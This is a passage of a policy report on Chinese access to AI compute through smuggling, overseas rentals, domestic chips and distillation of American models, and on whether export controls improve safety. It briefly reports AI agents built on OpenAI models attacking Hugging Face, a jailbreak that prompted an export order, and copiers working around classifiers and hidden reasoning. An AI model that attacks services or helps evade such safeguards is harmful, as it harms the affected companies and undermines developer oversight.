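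Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as competitive as the last. Suppose every major Chinese model is two months behind at release. With a release every six months, the gap grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it grows to fourteen and averages eight. To stay only two months behind at release, Moonshot would have to use the extra time to improve each model, since a finished design released six months late would be eight months behind.

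Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, was planned for November but is already late. American efforts to stop Chinese developers from copying American models' answers caused part of the delay. A source told The Business Times that new computing restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that restrictions on copying mainly slow the updates between major models, while limits on overseas computing affect the large pretraining runs for the major models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

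Tom's Hardware writes that the combined pressure could leave Chinese models nine months behind, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released a model sooner by building on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. It published the new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says that a new design lets the model perform as well as others three or four times its size.

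## Other ways Chinese developers obtain compute and capability

Chip sales approved by the US government supply only part of the computing power Chinese developers use. They also buy smuggled chips, rent chips abroad and use chips made in China, and they save computing power by copying American models and methods. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, IFP estimated in 2026 that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s from all sources and would have 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips. Such estimates are rough. In the spring, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, had counted only 2.5 to 2.8 million, and growth since then probably explains only part of the difference.

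### Smuggled chips

A smuggler needs a company outside China that can order servers without arousing suspicion. The company takes delivery in a third country and passes the servers to brokers, who sell them to Chinese buyers. Trading the chips is legal within China, so sellers can advertise online. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 NVIDIA A100s, an older chip, to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

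In the largest case, American prosecutors announced in March 2026 the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of NVIDIA hardware. According to the indictment, the company that ordered the servers could not store or use so many, and most of them went on to China. Prosecutors specifically trace $510 million of servers to China in the indictment.

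Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power there at the time. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one based on chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers and the other on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals.

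Publicly alleged diversions add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of them. Neither case has been proved in court. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

Trade statistics provide some separate support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Individually documented shipments add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total.

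### What investigators know about Megaspeed

Megaspeed was one of NVIDIA's bigger customers. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs since 2023, but that NVIDIA had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the other 50,000 are suspected to have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Most of the 50,000 appear to be Blackwells, so together they would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s.

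American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked NVIDIA for records of its sales to the company, according to Raj in *Explained*. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The Commerce Department waited until 23 November 2026 to add Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed company, which officials usually refuse.

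The department based the listing on a risk of diversion, which is a weaker claim than saying that diversion took place. The Justice Department has an open criminal inquiry, and Singapore is examining whether Megaspeed broke its laws. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that, as of late November, nobody had established that the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American officials also suspect its founder, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects that accusation, which would not by itself show where the chips are.

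McGuire, the former National Security Council official, doubts that the listing will do much. Commerce left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that use American technology, including most of NVIDIA's chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the gap mainly concerns weaker ones. The timing matters more, because NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, and a listing can't bring back chips that have already left.

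Smuggling has practical limits too. Buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and large orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order triggered an on-site inspection by NVIDIA staff, though Epoch AI still lists the deal as a suspected success. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. The November licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries should make it harder to supply new front companies.

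### Signs of Blackwell chips in published weights

In November 2026, UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported numerical patterns from Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper chips, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

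The method relies on the random-looking numbers that software assigns to a model's weights before training. An algorithm computes these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The GPU divides this work among its processing units, and the number of units affects where each number ends up. Hopper chips have 132 units, Blackwell B200s and B300s have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152. Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few almost untouched, so a researcher can search for the seed and chip layout that would have produced the values of those few.

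DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a real B300 chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights selected for the test, 445 of them exactly, but an H100 could not reproduce them. The group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

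This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting weights, but weaker evidence about the training, because a developer could set up a model on one machine and train it on others. The patterns also can't show where the chips were or who owned them, so they don't distinguish smuggling from renting. Specially configured AMD chips could in principle leave the same pattern, though the group ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other models. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the work but hasn't named them. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

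In July Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 match a GB200 or GB300, which is consistent with Kratsios's claim about the hardware but doesn't confirm where the chips were.

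UnemploymentLabs estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each took thousands of Blackwells running for two to three months. It estimated that some of the clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, or roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips at its assumed price of $70,000 each. The group isn't confident in these numbers. If they are even roughly right, a developer can train a leading Chinese model without a data centre the size of Meta's, and refusing to sell Blackwells did not stop several of the best Chinese developers from using them.

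Other companies seem to have managed without. The newest models examined from Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent carry Hopper patterns.

### Renting chips in South-East Asia

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them before the November rule, because the customer didn't have to move any hardware and apparently broke no law. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance had plans for 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, costing more than $2.5 billion.

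IFP estimated that rented chips would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, roughly a million H100 equivalents, with about three-quarters of it in South-East Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP expected the share to reach 31% a year later. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth, but at a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, when counting only chips suited to training leading models. Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, and one large cluster is more useful for a big training run than the same number of chips scattered among many owners.

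Providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so the true figure could be higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the range at 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower number comes from reported deals, and the upper one is all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide. King thinks the true figure is near the lower end. The bank Natixis looked at data-centre tenants and linked 32% of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

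ChinaTalk calls the November rule a landmark, but thinks enforcement became doubtful when Trump helped Huang return to NVIDIA. The rule leaves out data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. Carnegie suggests that Chinese companies have preferred data centres in other countries because American agencies can more easily monitor activity in the United States. The Indian Express reports that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

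The loss would be uneven. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres. Low revenue also limits how much compute Chinese developers can rent. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

### Chips made in China

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, in a line called Ascend. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimated in the spring that Chinese companies would produce about a million AI chips in 2026, including 300,000 to 600,000 of Huawei's flagship Ascend 910C. It rated the 910C slightly below NVIDIA's H20 for training. Epoch AI expects the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4% of NVIDIA's.

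Jensen Huang has argued that Chinese companies can largely make up for weaker chips by linking four or ten times as many and running them on cheap electricity. Huawei already sells systems that link large numbers of chips, and says it has put more than 1,000 units of one such system into operation. But chip supply limits this approach, because Chinese factories make fewer AI chips than American companies order, and the chips they make are weaker. Fierce competition among Chinese developers also splits the supply into many small clusters.

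Two shortages limit production. Chinese factories struggle to make enough processors, partly because Washington has pressed the Dutch company ASML not to sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits. Much of Huawei's output has relied on a finite stockpile of processors that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made before the controls tightened. The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI considers this the main obstacle to higher output. A Chinese company that designs its own chip could instead pay a foreign factory to make it, but the November rule restricted that option too.

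Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the more demanding job of pretraining large ones. However, Z.ai trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it did the same with its language model LongCat-2.0. Serving customers on domestic chips also frees NVIDIA chips for research, so domestic chips can speed up development even if they are never used to train a leading model.

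Supply should improve, as Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a chip designed for training, by nine months to early 2027. Analysts told VOA that Huawei may partly replace lost rentals during that year, although they expect the gap between Chinese and American models to widen first.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer use fewer chips because its own model doesn't have to find good answers by itself. Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to repair software. On its own, the model might fail hundreds of times before it finds a repair that works, and each attempt uses computing power. An American model may provide a working repair on the first try, along with the steps that led to it. The Chinese developer can test these repairs automatically and train on the ones that work.

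CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the American company's chips do the compute-intensive part of the work, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free for other work. This doesn't require stealing the American model's weights. Other Chinese developers can then learn from that developer's model, which is often free to download.

Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such campaigns by Chinese companies, in breach of their terms of service. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million and concentrated on agents that write software. In September Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. China has rejected the accusations, and Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes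 to the model's design.

American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to spot suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers collect 90–99% less data as a result, but it expects them to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does less to prevent copying in programming, because customers have to see the code and the actions the model takes on their own machines. Programming and building exploits require similar skills, so copying may be hardest to stop in one of the areas that matter most for misuse.

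### Following the leader without copying its answers

Besides using answers from the leader's models, a developer that stays a few months behind can read about techniques that have already worked, hire people who know them, and buy training data at a fraction of the launch price. Knowing that something is possible also saves a great deal of searching. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first. Methods like these help a developer catch up with the leader but not overtake it, because a developer that has caught up has nothing left to imitate.

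Chinese developers have also found their own efficient methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese research shifted towards smaller, cheaper and more efficient models after the 2022 controls. Chinese developers also increased their activity on open-model software projects much more than American developers did around major American policy events. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused either change, but it fits Dean Ball's suggestion that a shortage of chips encourages open release.

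### ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an estimate of how a slowdown by American developers would affect Chinese AI. It uses "drafting", a cycling term, for everything a developer gains by following close behind another. Distillation is the largest part, but drafting also includes cheaper data, published research, gossip and theft.

The estimate is based on a gap of six to seven months between Chinese and American models, and on IFP's work on how large that gap would be without drafting. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent. From the past relationship between computing power and capability, IFP calculated that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's own work on distilling its R1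 model, IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Without drafting, Chinese models would therefore be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's figure implies a little over three months per doubling, which is within the range of two and a half to five months derived earlier from released models. The central estimate is reasonable but far from certain, because the full range would give an expected lead of 10 to 20 months and make drafting worth anywhere from about 3 to 13 months.

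ChinaTalk thinks 6.5 months is, if anything, too low for drafting as a whole, because IFP counted only distillation. It also suspects the American lead is about two months longer than released models suggest, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. Some researchers instead think copying matters less than IFP estimates. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from a stronger model give reasoning training a useful start, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the effect of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed to be very mixed. If they are right, either Chinese developers are unusually efficient or extra computing power improves models less than IFP thinks. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are unusually efficient,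 because developers with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

If American companies slowed down by accepting limits on computing power or on using AI to do AI research, ChinaTalk expects they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. At IFP's rate, giving up half their computing power would cut their computing advantage from 16-fold to 8-fold and their lead without drafting from 13 months to just under 10. If drafting still closed half the gap, the actual lead would shrink from six and a half months to about five. A lasting freeze would reduce the lead further, because Chinese computing power, which IFP expects to almost double in 2027, would eventually catch up.

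In the other, companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back for longer to test it. ChinaTalk concludes that this would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it, because Chinese developers would have to wait for the models they learn from. As a simplified illustration, suppose that Chinese developers match an American model either seven months after its release or, working alone, 13.5 months after its completion, whichever comes first.

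| American company holds the model for | Chinese match, months after completion | Months after American release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 | 7 |
| 6 months | 13 | 7 |
| 12 months | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 13.5 | 4.5 months before it |

Delaying an American model's release by six months also delays the Chinese model by six months, so the Americans lose nothing relative to China. A longer delay doesn't hold Chinese developers back any further, because they reach the same level by themselves. If drafting behind the American model saves them only two months, they reach that point much sooner. They would then match the model nine months after its completion, and a six-month delay would leave a public lead of three months instead of seven.

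The calculation assumes that nothing leaks during the delay. Stolen weights, departing employees, a published paper or copying by anyone with early access would all shorten the wait for Chinese developers. Better defences against distillation would bring some of the same benefit without a delay, so a delay would add less. American companies would also lose sales during the delay, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of that money would go to Chinese rivals.

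ChinaTalk infers that the United States could regulate its own developers without waiting for an agreement with China. The numbers support this for delays of a few months, such as the time needed for serious testing before release, but give much less support for a long pause. They are also a reason to worry less about the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, since a country gives up less by being careful when its rival depends on copying.

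### What a single chip decision changes

The table uses these estimates to compare decisions on the same scale. It starts from IFP's total of 4.6 million H100 equivalents and uses the range of two and a half to five months per doubling. It assumes that Chinese companies don't replace what they lose and that IFP's total excludes the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

| Change | Effect on China's computing power | Effect on Chinese development |
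|---|---|---|
| Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | 13% more | 2–4 weeks faster |
| Chinese companies lose the 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | 14% less | 2–5 weeks slower |
| They lose all rented chips, about 1 million H100 equivalents | 22% less | 1–2 months slower |
| They lose both smuggled and rented chips | 36% less | 1.5–3 months slower |
| Distillation stops | No direct change | About 6.5 months slower, by IFP's estimate |

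National averages hide large differences between companies. By the earlier calculation, the same Hong Kong chips could save two or three months for a developer that starts with 100,000 H200s. Moonshot would lose far more than the average company if it could no longer rent. Rentals make up a third of the computing power suited to leading models, and losing a third would set Chinese developers back one and a half to three months. ChinaTalk's title attributes a six-month lead to the November rule, but that is a lead in computing power and doesn't account for progress from better methods.

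Most of these effects would be smaller because companies can substitute one source of compute for another. If a company loses 30,000 rented chips, buys 10,000 smuggled ones and moves 5,000 chips' worth of customer requests to Huawei hardware, its net loss is 15,000 chips, half the original. The same applies when Washington loosens a rule, since a company that can buy H200s may rent fewer Blackwells. Officials who look at only one route will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of a decision about it.

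Limits on chip supply would slow Chinese developers more if distillation also became difficult. A developer that can no longer collect an American model's answers has to generate its own, which takes many more chips.

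## Whether slowing Chinese developers reduces the danger

People debating chip exports often merge the claim that controls slow Chinese developers with the claim that slower Chinese development makes unsafe models rarer or later. The estimates above support the first claim, although most single decisions change the pace by only weeks or a few months. The second doesn't automatically follow, because a developer's choices about testing and release matter as much as its speed.

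Reducing the number of unsafe models achieves little by itself, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. Cutting the number from five to one hardly protects anyone if the last one is free to download. When the first unsafe model appears matters much more than how many there are.

### When a delay helps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer would finish a dangerous model in month 6 without chip controls and in month 9 with them. Once the model is finished, the developer can either publish the weights immediately or keep the model on its own machines, behind filters, for five months.

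| Chip controls | Model finished | Wait before publishing weights | Unsafe model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Month 6 | 5 months | Month 11 |
| Yes | Month 9 | 5 months | Month 14 |
| Yes | Month 9 | None | Month 9 |

If the developer's release policy stays the same, the controls delay the unsafe model by three months. But if the chip shortage leads the developer to release the model immediately, it appears two months earlier than it would have without controls. Controls reduce the danger only if they delay development by more than they shorten the wait before release.

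Chinese developers already wait little before publishing model weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after announcing the model, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A new restriction can't shorten these waits by much, so it would probably delay the next unsafe Chinese model. It is harder to say whether these companies would have kept their models closed if Washington had never restricted chips.

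Delaying Chinese developers also does no good unless somebody uses the extra months. Defenders can repair software in that time, and American developers can test their models and improve their safeguards.

### The safety case for controls

Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, is now Anthropic's head of national security. In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said AI could probably repeat the Equifax breach, a huge theft of credit records, for less than 50 cents in model fees. He expected AI to gain transformative abilities within three years and thought the United States shouldn't let the race be close during that time. Three months later, he told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up.

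A longer lead gives defenders more time with a restricted American model before attackers can download an equally good one. By the earlier estimates, Chinese development overall would speed up by two to four weeks if Beijing let in the H200s stored in Hong Kong. At the invented repair rate used earlier, 1,500 flaws a month, maintainers could fix roughly 700 to 1,400 flaws in that time. That extra time is a real benefit, but only if the American developer keeps its model closed and gives defenders access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

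Anthropic's Dario Amodei emphasises a different benefit, which is that a larger lead would let democracies slow down more. He argues that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese developers would overtake them. At Davos in January 2026 he said American companies couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea so that Boeing could profit. When ChinaTalk asked how he could support export controls after years of warnings about an AI race, he answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He was worried about a race between equally matched countries, which he thinks controls make less likely.

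Amodei also thinks that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replies that Amodei mostly asserts this without demonstrating it. A country can lead in benchmark scores and trail in drones, factories or cyber defence, so a claim about "a lead" means little unless it specifies the field, the size of the lead and how long it would last.

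In the tests described earlier, Chinese models resisted misuse much less well than American ones, which supports part of Amodei's claim. There is less evidence that American companies are safer in their own laboratories. Amodei himself cites the attack on Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI's models, and says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

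In May 2026, Anthropic also argued that democracies need to lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. One small sign of such influence on safeguards is that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for a similar reason. This single delay doesn't prove that Z.ai was following Anthropic's example, but it is consistent with the argument.

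The other two prominent supporters don't work for an AI company. Chris McGuire wants the largest possible lead along with separate talks on safety. David Feith, who was also on the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee in June that Mythos was a warning and that similar moments in biology were probably coming. But *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) is mainly about military strength, surveillance and economic power. Controls could help with all three without affecting whether a criminal can misuse a model.

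### Will American developers spend the lead on safety?

Amodei's argument depends on American developers using their lead to be careful. If controls add two months to the lead and developers spend a quarter of their lead on safety, they gain two weeks of safety work. The controls add no safety work if developers spend none of the lead on it, although defenders might still benefit.

The Trump administration has mostly treated the lead as something to extend. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, his former AI czar, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. Feith told the senators that export controls fit well with light regulation at home. That combination is consistent as a policy for staying ahead, but it removes the link between controls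 and American caution that Amodei relies on.

Qian interviewed people in Washington and found nobody who could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian argues that a larger lead might not help, because Americans judge China's progress partly by things that have little to do with the best models, and often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Better export controls wouldn't correct those impressions. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

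Competition among American companies is a further obstacle. A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its American rivals. If Anthropic paused for six months and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic would fall behind, but the American lead over China would stay about the same. A company might therefore refuse to slow down even if China were five years behind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that a slowdown would require coordination. A law that binds every American developer could provide it, but Congress has not passed one.

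Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, has sometimes given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for safety, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. Since he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate, he doubts that the safety improvements justify the faster race.

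There is some evidence of restraint, but from only one company. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Six weeks is about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead. Amodei calls such measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

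The US government has shown some restraint too. In June it issued an export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. A jailbreak and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently prompted the order, according to a discussion with McGuire on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Officials accepted the loss of a leading American model while Chinese developers were only months behind.

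Diario TI reports that Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but his wider call for pacing grew out of faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face. There is no sign that a growing lead prompted either the delay or the order on Fable 5, since most estimates put the lead at three to seven months throughout the year. A larger lead may make caution easier to defend politically, but it doesn't seem to cause it.

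### How much of a lead safety needs

Some supporters of stronger safeguards think the American lead is already long enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, worth one to two years of progress, and argued that safety rules would cost too little to affect the race noticeably. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar case for pacing, using a ratio of nine to one. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, each extra chip can run more AI researchers, so a lead in chips matters more than a few months' lead in models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also found that some kinds of slowdown would reduce the lead only slightly.

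If these estimates are right, the United States could require several weeks of testing before each release without new chip restrictions. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, mostly for research on alignment, which concerns loss of control more than misuse. That is much longer than the measured lead of American models over Chinese ones, so his plan needs either tighter chip controls or Chinese cooperation.

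These optimistic estimates also depend partly on existing controls. Parrack considers the failure of these controls as an objection to pacing, because a chip advantage is useful only while it lasts. Controls may therefore be necessary for a long American slowdown, but they aren't sufficient.

### The case for selling older chips

Jensen Huang and officials such as Jeffrey Kessler defend chip sales as good for American technology companies. The argument is that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, earn NVIDIA money for research, and leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. According to Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Sacks wanted to let NVIDIA sell China everything except its latest generation. Huang is less worried about China, and told CNN in 2025 that he didn't think it mattered who got there first.

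NVIDIA's revenue doesn't pay for safeguards on Chinese models, and a Chinese developer can train an unsafe model on American chips as easily as on Huawei's. Chinese developers' dependence on American chips could improve safety if the US government used it to obtain safeguards, but the licence conditions for the H200 don't require any.

The best safety argument for selling chips to China is that controls may push it to build a strong chip industry sooner. In that case, controls would slow Chinese developers now but leave Washington unable to slow them later, when models are more dangerous. Paul Triolo makes this point in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He notes that some supporters of controls think American developers could need a decade to gain a clear advantage, and he expects Chinese chipmakers to have made huge progress by then.

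Feith replies that China has built strong industries in solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to push it. Chhabra calls this pattern "buy it until you can make it", after which China pushes out the American supplier. These examples show that selling a product to China doesn't stop it from developing its own, but controls could still affect how quickly it does so. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which American restrictions appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology.

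China's increased effort has not yet produced many chips, however. Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, in 2026, about 1–2% of the United States' 6.89 million. He also expects the gap in quality, now five to eight times, to grow to as much as 17 times in 2027.

Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s has already weakened the dependence argument. Feith suggests that some officials may have wanted to force Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells or may already have had better chips from other sources. In any of these cases, permission to buy older chips did little to weaken Beijing's support for its own chipmakers. Chinese developers still depended on American chips, which they got through smuggling and rentals.

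The timing of the danger affects which side has the better argument. Chhabra accepts that Washington can't stop China from building its own chips and defends export controls as a way to get through the next few years. If dangerous capabilities arrive in that period, as recent cyber tests suggest, a delay now is worth more than influence over China's chip supply in 2035. Someone who expects the worst dangers much later has more reason to preserve that influence.

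### Does a chip shortage encourage open release?

OpenAI's Dean Ball thinks that Chinese companies publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. If he is right, chip controls delay Chinese models but also weaken the safeguards on them.

Jin and colleagues have published the most detailed evidence on this claim. They counted how often users of GitHub, a website where programmers share software, copied (or "forked") a project into their own accounts. They compared this activity before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 (which funded American chip factories), the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and further restrictions in December 2024.

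After these events, weekly copies of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project among users the researchers classed as Chinese and 0.012 among those classed as American, or about 14 extra copies a week per 100 projects compared with one. The difference was largest around the rules that directly restricted chips. The researchers also compared language-model projects with other software, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity as the explanation.

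This is suggestive, but the measure of nationality is crude. The study assigned all activity up to hour 17 of the day to China and the rest to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and much of the American morning. Other events also overlapped with the policy changes. DeepSeek released its V3 model a few weeks after the December 2024 restrictions, which probably drew programmers to open models regardless of the restrictions. Jin and colleagues report an association and don't claim to have proved a cause.

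The study also doesn't directly support the claim about safeguards, because it measured the copying of open projects. Such copying shows that programmers want open models, but not why Moonshot or Z.ai published their weights or whether they would have kept them private if they had had more chips.

Chinese developers may also have other motives for releasing their models openly. Before the chip controls, China's government promoted open and collaborative innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy and supported open-source communities in its 2021 five-year plan. Xi called for open-source development again at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Open release has also made Chinese models popular around the world, including in the United States, though 80,000 Hours points out that it is hard to make money that way. Low revenue limits how many chips a company can rent, so open release may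 be a cause of the chip shortage as well as a result.

Controls may have strengthened a preference that already existed. To estimate by how much, researchers would need to compare the release decisions of Chinese companies that have many chips with those of companies that have few, or check whether companies that lose overseas rentals under the November rule become more open. Jin and colleagues' data end too early for the second approach.

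Triolo suggests easing controls on chips for running models, as a way to build trust with Beijing. Having more of these chips could also help a Chinese company keep a model on its own servers instead of publishing its weights. But the chips also speed up development, and the company could still publish the weights after getting them. Triolo wants the whole industry to publish model weights, because he thinks openness would make governments less suspicious of one another. Publishing weights might reduce the risk of conflict, but it would make misuse easier.

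### Testing with few chips

A chip shortage might also lead developers to skip safety tests to use every chip for training. No study has measured this, but testing is probably too cheap for this to be a convincing explanation for weak safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute paid $6.12 for each cyber task it gave GLM-5.2, so 10,000 such tasks would cost about $61,000. UnemploymentLabs estimated that some Chinese training clusters cost more than $200 million.

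Running filters for every customer takes more computing power, because each filter is another program that has to read the requests or answers. A company short of chips might make its filters smaller or leave them out. But this affects only models that stay on the developer's servers, because users can remove the filters from an open-weight model.

Chinese developers probably lack time for safety testing more than they lack computing power. ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, while American companies often keep theirs in-house for months. A company may hurry more if it fears falling further behind or if it sees a chance to take the lead. Chinese rules don't require tests for dangerous capabilities, which explains the lack of testing at least as well as a lack of chips does.

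### Whether controls make the race more dangerous

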